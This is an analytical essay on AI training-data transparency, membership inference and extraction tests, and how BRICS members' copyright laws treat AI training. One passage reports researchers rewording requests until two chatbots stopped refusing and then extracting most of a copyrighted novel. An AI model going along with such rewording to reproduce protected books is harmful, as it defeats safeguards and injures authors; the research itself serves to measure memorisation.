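Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026. They found four, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points, for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it). The summary for Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while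 Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. In the part of the form on the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a right holder can learn. The image company Bria scored 95% for usefulness, although its summary reveals little. Bria uses only licensed pictures, and the form requires little information about those.

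Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 by that week (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that probably need one but lack it. ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent have published summaries, so companies from a BRICS country now disclose in Europe some of what the leaders asked for in Rio.

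The grades for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which edition they had used, so a publisher could not check whether that edition contained its pages.

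The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU also asked more than 30 companies that week, including some that had published no summary, how they comply with copyright rules. This pressure may improve the summaries, but it will not tell an author whether a developer used her book, because the AI Office does not check for the use of particular works.

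A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings, by OpenAI and Anthropic, as broad, with no details of specific datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels and argues that they often miss their aims because policymakers have made little use of research on which disclosures work. The European and Californian experience fits that criticism, since even a better-written summary would do little for an author who wants to know about one book.

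### Membership inference

Researchers can also test a model from outside, without the developer's help. In membership inference, they try to work out whether a given text was in the training data:

1. They measure how well the model predicts each piece of the text from the pieces before it.
2. They estimate how well it would have done without ever seeing the text, ideally by training similar models themselves, some with the text and some without.
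3. If the real model does much better than that estimate, they infer that the text was in its training data.

The second step is difficult because a model may predict a formulaic press release almost perfectly without having been trained on it, while a text that appeared once among billions in the training data may leave hardly any trace. Some tests have looked impressive only because the "unseen" texts were newer than the others, so the researchers were really detecting the texts' dates.

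Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the best methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data, at an unusually large scale. They trained many models of up to a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on ordinary web text. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method identified the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. For many individual texts, the result changed with random details of the training run, so it was no better than a coin toss. Commercial models are far larger, and an outsider cannot afford to train copies of them for comparison.

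Even a much better test would cause trouble in a payment scheme. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of unused works, a collecting society that ran it on a million works a developer had never used would send out 10,000 false claims. A newspaper can get stronger evidence by testing thousands of its articles together, because weak signals add up, but that evidence applies to the archive as a whole and does not identify which articles the developer used.

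### Extraction

In extraction, researchers try to make a model reproduce a text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this with 200 books from Books3 and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the book and give the model the first 50.
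2. Calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each correct token in turn.
3. Count the second half as extracted if that probability is at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand.
4. Move ten characters further into the book and repeat, which for *The Great Gatsby* means about 27,000 passages.
5. Work out what share of the book lies within at least one extracted half.

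One in a thousand is a very high probability for reproducing 50 exact tokens. A model that assigned each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the whole run only about 0.5% of the time, since 0.9 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.005.

Most models had memorised hardly anything of most books, but there were striking exceptions. The following figures give the share of two books that each model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries, a stricter standard than the one in step 3.

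| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta, 2023) | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI, 2023) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", though they had to supply the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

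To rule out lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Meta had finished training the Llama models. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. For one new novel, the highest chance of reproducing any other passage was about one in 10 quadrillion. So if a model can reproduce a long and distinctive passage, one can safely conclude that it has memorised it.

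The researchers could calculate these probabilities because they had the models' parameters. With a closed chatbot, an outsider usually has to ask for the text and see what comes back. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues gave four chatbots the opening of a book and kept asking for more. They recovered 77% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so Ahmed's team varied the wording until they got past the safeguards. They then recovered 96% of the book from Claude but 4% from GPT-4.1, which soon refused to continue. All four are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

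### What the tests can prove about one book

A successful extraction is good evidence that the passage is in the model, and the Munich court treated ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics as such evidence. But extraction does not show where the developer got the passage. Cooper and colleagues extracted a few famous quotations that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from a Microsoft model that had not been trained on the book. The quotations included lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. An author needs a longer or less quotable passage to rule out the possibility that the model learned it from another work. Even then, she can't show from the output alone whether the developer bought the book, licensed it or downloaded it from a pirate library.

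Failure to extract a text from a model doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on it. The data Meta used included *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta, yet the researchers could extract almost none of the book from any model. The result also depends on how many tokens the researchers start from. With 50 tokens, they extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, but with 800 they extracted nearly 80%.

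These tests therefore work best for famous books, which are quoted and copied widely online. The novelist in Kerala, whose book has only one copy online, would probably find nothing even if a developer had used all of it, so she needs disclosure more than J.K. Rowling does.

### Trade secrets and cost

Developers argue that their choice of data is a large part of what makes one model better than another, and that a full list of the data would let rivals copy years of work. In December 2025, xAI made this argument in a lawsuit against the California law, claiming the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation.

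The argument for secrecy is convincing for the proportions of different sources and the way a developer filters them. But an author only needs to know whether her book was used, and a developer could tell her through a search page without publishing a list. Rivals might query the page in bulk, but limiting the number of searches would slow them down, and using a confidential auditor instead would avoid the problem altogether. The case for secrecy is also weak for ordinary web pages, because any competitor can crawl them too. Developers have another reason to keep quiet, since a list of works would make it easier to sue them.

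The cost objection is that developers could never identify every copyright owner across billions of web pages, because copyright arises without registration and a single page may contain an article, three photographs and forty readers' comments, all with different owners. But a developer could record the address, date and a digital fingerprint of each file when collecting it, and leave owners to search for their own works. This would cost much less than finding the owners. Fingerprints are also better for privacy than a full-text search, which could let strangers look up personal details in the training data.

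Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small organisations wrote good versions of the shorter European summary before any of the big companies had published theirs. Small developers may have had an easier task, because several of them relied mainly on public or licensed datasets, but a company that can afford to train a leading model has the resources to complete the form.

A government could also discourage secrecy by putting the burden of proof on developers, as India's committee would. A searchable record would make that burden much easier to meet.

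### Labels on what comes out

The leaders also want transparency about outputs, for which the usual measure is labelling. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required developers to put a machine-readable mark on text, pictures, sound and video that their systems generate, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

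OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses two systems. Content Credentials attach to a file a signed record of which tool made it and how it was later edited, but a screenshot does not keep that record. SynthID, which Google developed, hides a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, which software can often still detect after cropping or compression.

If an illustrator finds a picture online that looks like her work, she may learn from these marks that an AI system made it, and perhaps whose system it was, but not whether the developer had trained it on her drawings. All the training pictures adjust the same set of numbers, so nobody can tell just by inspecting those numbers which drawings contributed to a new one. Researchers can estimate the influence of individual works, but not yet reliably enough to divide up money.

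Chatbots that fetch web pages, however, can identify the pages they retrieve, so they can link to them and count how often they use each one. A newspaper could charge based on that count. Such links and counts are probably the most useful kind of output transparency for right holders, but labelling rules do not require them.

Right holders could learn even more from a log of everything a chatbot has written, because they could search it for their own sentences. But such a log also contains what users typed, including details of their illnesses and quarrels. When a New York court ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations as evidence in their copyright cases, the company objected that this would invade users' privacy.

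## How far the members' own laws match the call

BRICS members' copyright laws appear to differ on AI training, although their leaders wrote of "our shared approaches to AI" in the Rio AI statement. Suppose a company copies a newspaper's free website without permission, trains a chatbot on the articles and sells the chatbot, all inside one country. This is probably lawful in India for now, while Russia's Civil Code suggests it is unlawful there. Chinese judges have been lenient about the training and stricter about what the system produces. Brazil's law, as written, requires permission, but a court has to decide whether that requirement covers AI.

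### China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must train on data from lawful sources and must not infringe other people's intellectual property, but the regulators did not say whether training on a work without permission counts as infringement. The Copyright Law lists permitted uses, including private study and small-scale copying for research, but has no exception for text and data mining.

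Chinese courts have begun to fill the gap in cases about pictures of fictional characters. The first concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe a website that produced pictures of him for anyone who typed his name. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the company behind the site liable for infringement. The right holder also wanted Ultraman removed from the training data. The Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily (2026) reports that the court refused because it had no direct evidence that the company had trained on the pictures. Ma and colleagues write that the court did not rule on training because a third party had supplied the drawing function.

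A Hangzhou court did discuss AI training in December 2024, in another Ultraman case. Users of an AI platform had made and shared models that drew the character, and the court held the platform liable for helping them because it had not taken the necessary measures. But the judges thought training could be fair use if its purpose was not to reproduce a work's original expression and it did not harm the work's normal use. The law firm CMS calls this the first Chinese judgment to treat training as fair use.

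In a Shanghai case, a user had trained and published models that generated images of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that a district court held the user liable in November 2025 but cleared the platform. A higher court upheld both findings, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026). According to Workers' Daily, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court reasoned that an AI system infringes the right of reproduction only if its output reproduces the original work.

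If other courts follow that reasoning, a newspaper whose articles never reappear in a chatbot's answers will have no claim over the training. Ma and colleagues similarly count it as fair use if a model merely "memorises" works in its parameters without spreading them, provided that the developer took only a reasonable and necessary amount. The Munich court, however, treated memorised song lyrics as copies, so the same model could be lawful in Shanghai and infringing in Munich.

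MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* reports on a leading academic who argues that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use. In May 2026, 22 publishing and media organisations in China called on developers to get permission before using works. Zhang Hongbo, who runs China's collecting society for written works, told Workers' Daily that commercial developers should also pay, and offered blanket licences through societies like his.

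There is more agreement about piracy. Workers' Daily says the rule on consent has yet to be worked out in practice, but calls it a settled view that developers must not train on pirated material. In 2026, four Chinese government agencies made AI, including the copyright status of training data, a focus of their yearly campaign against online piracy. Li Zonghui, a law professor in Nanjing, told Shanghai Securities News (2026) that the source of the data is an important test of infringement.

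China's disclosure rules mainly serve the government. Under the 2023 measures, regulators, but not authors, can make a provider explain the sources, size and types of its training data. A 2024 technical standard recommends that providers publish a summary of the protected material in their data and answer outsiders' queries about it. If these steps were compulsory, they would give right holders much of what they want. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

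### India

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024, and Justice Amit Bansal refused its request for an interim injunction on 24 July 2026. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Bansal had to consider the training, ChatGPT's answers and whether Indian courts could hear the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026).

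On training, Bansal relied on India's exception for fair dealing. An American judge can weigh the fairness of any kind of use, but an Indian court considers fairness only if the use serves a purpose listed in the Copyright Act. Bansal accepted "private or personal use, including research" as that purpose. Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, reports his observation that developers use scraped data privately and do not give the public access to it.

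ANI appealed, arguing that Parliament wrote a list of specific exceptions and that an exception for private use cannot cover large-scale commercial exploitation (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). The wording seems to favour ANI. Most people would not call it private use when a company copies a news archive to build a product for hundreds of millions of customers, even if nobody outside the company sees the copies. Bansal's reading is easier to defend as policy. He feared that an injunction would hold back Indian language models and harm millions of Indians who use ChatGPT for free.

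ANI also lost its claim over ChatGPT's answers. Bansal found that the answers drawn from web pages the chatbot had just fetched were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. ANI also had not shown that the model had memorised its work, which is hard for an outsider to prove.

All of this is provisional because Bansal was deciding only whether to restrain OpenAI before a trial. Thyagarajan points out that the ruling does not mean developers never need a licence.

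Although OpenAI won, it too has challenged part of the ruling. In a filing on 21 November, it asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). The court had listed the appeal for 5 December 2026.

If ANI and OpenAI both succeeded on these points, India would have a strict rule that applied only to developers who train in India. An Indian start-up would need ANI's permission to train on its articles, while OpenAI could train on them in another country and sell the result in India. That would be nearly the opposite of what the BRICS leaders seem to have wanted. The government's proposed compulsory royalty could avoid this if Parliament enacted it in a form that covered models trained abroad.

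### Brazil

Brazil's Copyright Act of 1998 requires the author's prior and express permission to reproduce a work or store it in a computer, unless an exception applies. The exceptions are narrow and do not mention data mining. But the country's Superior Court of Justice has treated the list as a set of examples, so a developer can argue for an exception that is not listed.

In August 2025, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in São Paulo for using its journalism without permission or payment. It asked the court to stop the practice and award compensation, alleging both copyright infringement and unfair competition. The competition claim could matter more if ChatGPT paraphrases Folha's stories, because the court can consider whether one business is profiting from another's work.

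Brazil's AI bill would require AI developers to pay for the copyrighted works they use. Until it becomes law, a Brazilian newspaper has to rely on the 1998 Copyright Act or sign a contract with the developer.

### Russia, South Africa, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates

The copyright statutes of these four countries have no provisions written for AI training. Copying normally needs consent, so a developer without it can train on protected works only if an older exception is broad enough to cover that use.

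Russia's Civil Code is the least accommodating to unauthorised AI use. A right holder's failure to forbid a use does not count as permission, so a developer cannot use a work merely because its right holder has not opted out. The code allows some free use for scientific and educational purposes, mostly quotation and similar uses, but a company that copies whole websites for a commercial chatbot would struggle to qualify.

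South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 allows fair dealing for research, private study, and personal or private use. The wording is close to India's, so a South African judge could borrow Bansal's reasoning, or ANI's objections to it. In 2024 parliament approved a bill that would introduce a broader, American-style fair use exception, but President Cyril Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional Court. Separately, after an inquiry by the competition authority, Google agreed in November 2025 to a package worth 688 million rand for South African news media. The package is not a fee for AI training, but it came from the same complaint about platforms profiting from journalism.

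Indonesia's 2014 copyright law allows people to use works for education and research if they name the source and do not harm the owner's reasonable interests. A developer training a model on billions of web pages would struggle to name every source. Indonesia has shown more interest in international rules on payment, and has proposed a binding treaty on royalties for digital uses of copyright works.

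The United Arab Emirates has a 2021 copyright law with exceptions for personal copies, libraries, quotation and similar uses. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon models mainly on other people's web pages, taken from the public archive Common Crawl. When it released one of the models, Falcon-40B, in May 2023, the terms required companies to pay a 10% royalty once they earned over $1 million a year from it. The institute dropped the royalty within days.

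### The seven members compared

| Member | Does commercial training need consent? | Is payment due? | Must developers disclose training data? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unsettled; courts lean towards allowing it if the output copies nothing | No rule found that requires it | Yes, to regulators who ask; a public summary is only recommended | Regulation in force, plus court rulings |
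| India | Probably not, under the Delhi ruling | Not now; a committee has proposed a compulsory royalty | No rule found in force | Provisional ruling under appeal, plus a proposal |
| Brazil | Yes on the face of the 1998 Act | By contract; compulsory under the bill | Under the bill, a public summary | General law, plus a bill |
| Russia | Yes, unless a narrow exception applies | By contract | The Civil Code's copyright rules do not require it | General law |
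| South Africa | Yes, unless fair dealing covers it | By contract | The 1978 Act does not require it | General law |
| Indonesia | Yes, unless the research exception covers it | By contract | The 2014 law does not require it | General law |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless an exception applies | By contract | The 2021 law does not require it | General law |

The statutes in the last four countries all predate the boom in generative AI, so bills, court cases and ministry guidance may have changed the position there. "By contract" can also mean very little, because an owner whose consent is required can charge for it only if they know about the use and can afford to enforce the right.

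The members therefore have no common position on consent, where India and China differ from Russia, or on payment, where only Brazil and India have detailed plans. They have more in common in what they lack, since none of the statutes in the table gives an author a way to find out whether a developer used her book. The leaders never promised uniform laws and affirmed each country's right to set its own rules. Their phrase "appropriate protection" can describe every row of the table. But because it fits both an almost free licence to train and a strict duty to ask permission, it is hard to call it a common position.

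### Payment and open access

The leaders' other aims make agreement harder. In the same part of the Rio AI statement, they want copyright protection and payment, and also open-source development, the international transfer of technology and access to "quality data" for developing countries. Critics can argue that the two sets of aims conflict:

1. A language model needs a very large amount of text, and the best text is mostly under copyright.
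2. A duty to get consent or pay makes that text more expensive.
3. Big American and Chinese companies can absorb the expense, but a start-up in Jakarta or Johannesburg may not be able to.
4. So strict protection leaves fewer developers in poorer countries, and makes those countries more dependent on foreign models.

The strength of the third step depends on the kind of fee. If a collecting society charged every developer $20 million a year for its catalogue, the fee would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but four times revenue for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. If the society charged 1% of revenue instead, the large company would pay $100 million and the start-up $50,000. India's committee proposed a percentage partly for this reason, and Brazil's senators told negotiators to take the developer's size into account.

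A percentage would still leave the cost of finding out who owns what. Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at a university in Beijing, told Workers' Daily that checking rights before training would raise costs for small and medium-sized firms and discourage innovation. She wants regulators to concentrate on outputs, where infringement is easier to see and harm is easier to measure. That is a good argument about enforcement, but a focus on outputs gives nothing to an author whose work was used to train a model and does not appear in its outputs.

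Open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run, create a further difficulty. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it, and would then owe creators nothing under a charge set as a percentage of revenue. Other companies can run the model for paying customers, but creators get no share of that money unless the law charges those companies too.

Strict copyright law could also harm open models more than closed ones. If a model has memorised a novel, a company that keeps the model on its own servers can filter out answers that repeat the text. A developer that publishes the parameters cannot do this reliably, because users can remove the filter. In the Munich court's view, everyone who downloads the model also gets a copy of the novel. A cautious developer might therefore decide not to publish the parameters.

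But openness can also help right holders, since tests like the one Cooper and colleagues ran on *Harry Potter* need access to a model's parameters.

Governments could exempt non-commercial research, as Brazil's bill already does, and companies below a certain revenue. But a university could then train a model without paying and publish it, and a large company could build a product on it. The bill excludes company-controlled laboratories from its exemption, but an independent laboratory could still do this. Requiring payment from whoever sells the final service would close the gap, but it would mean collecting from many more companies.

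Shared public datasets would avoid the dispute for some material. Governments own or control court judgments, parliamentary debates, statistics and school textbooks, and libraries hold millions of books whose copyright has expired. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The two fairly small models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

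That is evidence that developers can do useful work without unlicensed books. But the Llama models in the comparison date from 2023, and the collection is mainly in English. Somebody would have to build the equivalent in Hindi, Portuguese, Zulu or Bahasa Indonesia, and a model would learn little about modern speech or current events from old books. The BRICS leaders called for cooperation on multilingual datasets, which would be one of the cheaper ways to reconcile their aims.

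### Which members gain

A country with many creators and few AI companies gains most from making AI companies pay for the work they use, as long as the money comes from abroad. Brazil is the clearest example, with a large music industry, major newspapers and no AI developer as large as the American or Chinese leaders. India has even more to sell, including its films, but it also wants to build its own models, and Bansal gave great weight to that goal. South Africa and Indonesia would welcome royalties from foreign companies, but a domestic fee might mostly burden their own start-ups.

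China gains from open access in a different way. Its companies are leading makers of open-weight models, so they benefit from cheap training data and from foreign adoption of their models. Fortune (2026) reports that developing countries often see these models as more affordable than their American rivals, which are mostly closed. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it expected to be the world's largest open model. But China's interests are mixed, because it also has publishers, studios and game companies that want to be paid, as the appeal by the 22 organisations shows.

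A country that adopts an open model gets the technology without paying for the training. A hospital in Bahia could run the model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. But the Brazilian writers whose work may have helped train it would receive nothing, and a Brazilian company selling its own model would have to compete with a free one. Openness therefore addresses part of the complaint about data colonialism, because it returns the product to the country, but it does not address the complaint about unpaid creators.

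China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) presents the differences between members as an advantage. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher in Shanghai, told the state-owned newspaper that China has the full industrial chain and open models, Russia and India have algorithms and talent, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have "abundant application scenarios". A sceptic could take that last phrase to mean that these three countries are places where other people's technology gets used.

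### Xi Jinping's proposal for open AI

In a speech to the other leaders at the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, argued for openness. The first of the five initiatives he listed was on "open source and inclusive AI" (Xi, 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*). He said China would lead in setting up a BRICS AI open source community, support cooperation on developing and using large language models, and hold seminars and training courses. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) called it a "zone", which sounds more formal than "community", the word in the official English text.

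The day before, Xi had urged members to encourage open-source development and invited them to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026). China founded that body in July with 28 other countries, including Brazil, Russia and Indonesia. Xi took up one of the aims the leaders had set out in Rio but not the one next to it. In the speech on the 13th, he did not mention copyright, payment to creators or the data on which the shared models would be trained.

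The other members did not adopt Xi's open-source AI plan. Their joint declaration, published a day before he presented it, did not mention the plan (Stan, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, 2026). India had reasons for caution, since it had used its own AI summit in Delhi to propose a path between Washington and Beijing (Hindustan Times, *Xi's open-source AI pitch*, 2026).

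By November the community had still not been formally established. *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Brazilian article, notes that the value to Brazil would depend on which components China shared and on what conditions. Brazilians could run and adapt a model with the parameters alone, but they would need the training data, or at least a good record of it, to check whether a developer had used Folha's articles. Brazil would also need its own computers and specialists. Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, wants the country to help shape the project rather than wait for it.

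Stan adds that Beijing was considering curbs on its own models. If it imposed them, developers abroad could keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get the next versions. A member that relied on Chinese models would then have the kind of dependency the leaders warned about in Rio.

### The charge of inconsistency

The leaders can be criticised for endorsing two popular causes and leaving others to reconcile them. They said that developers should pay creators for data, but also that data and technology should be easier for developers to get. The mismatch is conspicuous in China, which endorsed protection against unauthorised AI use while its courts were moving towards letting companies train without permission. India's government received a plan for compulsory payment just months before an Indian judge found that the use probably required no payment.

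The members' defenders can answer that copyright has always both protected authors and let others use their work. Governments give authors control over copying, then limit it for schools, libraries and researchers, and few people call this a contradiction. The leaders wrote of a "balance" in the same paragraph as the copyright clause. They also pursued both aims because they objected to a few companies taking material from everywhere and keeping the results to themselves. On that view, a company can either share what it builds or pay for what it took. Critics also shouldn't hold a court's ruling against the government that signed the statement, at least in countries where judges are independent.

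The defence works well for a closed commercial model, where a fee scaled to revenue charges poorer developers little. It works less well for a free model trained on a living novelist's books. She has not agreed to donate her work, even if many start-ups benefit from it, and a fee large enough to compensate her might stop the developer from giving the model away. Members would have to reduce her compensation to preserve access, or pay her from public money. The leaders' wording allows either choice, and Brazil and China appear to be moving towards different ones.

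## What the statement commits anyone to do

The Rio AI statement is a political commitment, so neither Brazil nor China breaks a legal obligation by departing from it. Governments make such commitments to tell each other what they intend to do, without intending them to be governed by international law. A government that ignores one may annoy its partners, but nobody can take it to court for doing so.

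BRICS governments could also have pursued the same call through a treaty, through their national laws or through a technical standard.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who has to follow it | What can happen to someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Governments | Nobody, in law | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Treaty | Governments that accept legal obligations, usually by ratifying the text | Those governments | A complaint from another government and, if the treaty provides for it, a case before a tribunal |
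| National law | A parliament or another body with authority | People, companies and public bodies in that country | Damages, a fine or a court order |
| Technical standard | Engineers and companies, usually through a standards organisation | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Products that don't work with other people's |

A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had made a binding agreement by signing the minutes of a meeting. Bahrain's minister protested that he had never intended to make one, but the judges relied on the text, which listed commitments the ministers had accepted. The BRICS leaders could therefore have made a "statement" binding by wording it that way.

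### The terms the leaders chose

In their AI statement, the BRICS leaders call what they agreed "a set of guidelines" meant to support "a constructive debate". The guidelines "should be applied through either domestic or applicable international frameworks" and through technical standards, so each government decides how to apply them at home. The leaders set no deadline, appointed nobody to check on progress and said they were open to revisiting the text.

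The guidelines also cover only non-military uses of AI. An army that trained its own translation model on a newspaper's archive would fall outside them. It is less clear whether they would apply to a company that trained the same model for the public and later sold it to the army.

The copyright clause lacks the parts that make a duty enforceable. The leaders' phrase "must be in place" doesn't specify who must act, what they must do, by when, or how others can check. A treaty could specify all four by stating that each party shall, within two years, give authors a legal right to payment when a developer trains on their works, and shall report every year on how many authors it has paid.

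The most concrete promise is in the last paragraph, where the leaders write that they "will coordinate efforts to promote" their approaches to AI, including these guidelines, in international forums. They commit themselves to act, and outsiders can see whether their diplomats do so.

BRICS governments have nothing on AI comparable to the treaty that the five members of the time signed in 2014 on the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, a $100 billion pool of currency for use in a financial crisis. Each member promised a precise amount, with $41 billion from China, $18 billion each from Brazil, India and Russia, and $5 billion from South Africa. Members were still negotiating over this treaty in 2026. According to the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026), their technical team had reached consensus on a proposal to revise it.

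The novelist in Kerala therefore could not sue a developer under the copyright clause. Her lawyer might cite the clause to an Indian judge as a sign of government policy, but the developer's lawyer could respond by citing the preceding sentence, about technology transfer and the public interest.

### Why negotiators write "appropriate"

BRICS decides by consensus, so if seven governments wanted compulsory payment and three did not, any of the three could block the text. The seven could then drop the subject, let the objectors record their dissent, or find a word that each government can interpret in its own way. "Appropriate" is such a word, because no government that accepts it has to seek a new law.

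At the foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May 2026, the members could not agree on a joint declaration, so India, as chair, issued its own statement, according to *The Delhi Meeting* in India's World. The main obstacle was the war involving Iran, on which the chair recorded only "differing views among some members". The paragraphs on Gaza and on shipping in the Red Sea carry notes that a member had reservations, but the paragraph on AI has no such note. The ministers may have agreed about AI, or the paragraph may have contained little to oppose.

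BRICS has no court, so no one can decide for its members what "fair remuneration" means. The European Union's Court of Justice did this for a similar phrase. A 2001 EU directive required "fair compensation" for authors in countries that let people copy music and books for private use. Governments understood the phrase differently until 2010, when the court ruled in a Spanish case, *Padawan*, that it had one meaning throughout the Union and that the amount must reflect the harm to authors, rather than the market price or a share of the gains.

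### What a non-binding text can do

Supporters of such texts argue that they slowly influence other people's decisions. For example, a Brazilian senator who wants AI companies to pay can tell a doubtful colleague that the president has already endorsed fair remuneration, together with the leaders of China and India. But Brazil's Senate passed its bill seven months before the Rio summit, and India appointed its copyright committee in April 2025, so the clause prompted neither effort. In Brazil's case, domestic politics more likely influenced the BRICS text than the reverse.

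There is better evidence that non-binding texts supply wording for later agreements and laws. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding principles on AI in May 2019. A month later the G20, which included all five BRICS members at the time, endorsed principles drawn from them. EU legislators later based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's, with small changes. Companies can now be fined under the Act, whose scope depends on that definition.

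The EU could borrow the definition because it was precise enough to put in a statute. The copyright clause could help put the subject on an agenda, but a legislator who copied it would still have to decide who pays, how much, and for which uses.

A treaty on genetic resources shows how long that can take. In 1999 Colombia complained that companies were patenting inventions based on plants and microbes from poorer countries without acknowledging where the material came from. Developing countries, prominently Brazil and India, pressed the point at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, for the next 25 years. In May 2024 WIPO's members adopted a treaty that would make patent applicants disclose the country of origin of the genetic resources on which an invention is based, but would not require anyone to pay. Authors want AI developers to have a very similar duty to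 disclose their inputs.

Critics of BRICS doubt that its texts lead to much. CENFA, an Indian group that campaigns for accountability in finance, complains that many clauses in the main Rio declaration repeat old positions and lack substantive commitment. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, wrote in 2026 that BRICS has often been "strongest in rhetoric and weakest in implementation". It makes an exception for the New Development Bank, which the members founded by treaty. The exception is fair, but the bank's founders gave it capital, staff and rules, which the AI statement lacks.

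### Measuring whether members keep their promises

To test such judgements, a research centre at RANEPA, a Russian state academy, counted 250 commitments that BRICS leaders made at their summit in Kazan, Russia, in October 2024. Its *BRICS 2024 Final report* covers what members did between 25 October 2024 and 21 May 2025, based on publicly available documents and media coverage.

The usual scoring method in such studies comes from work on the G7, a group of rich democracies, at the University of Toronto:

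1. Researchers choose a commitment and write down what would count as keeping it.
2. They give each country +1 if it has kept the commitment, 0 if it has done part of the work, and −1 if it has done nothing or the opposite.
3. They average the scores and often convert the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%.

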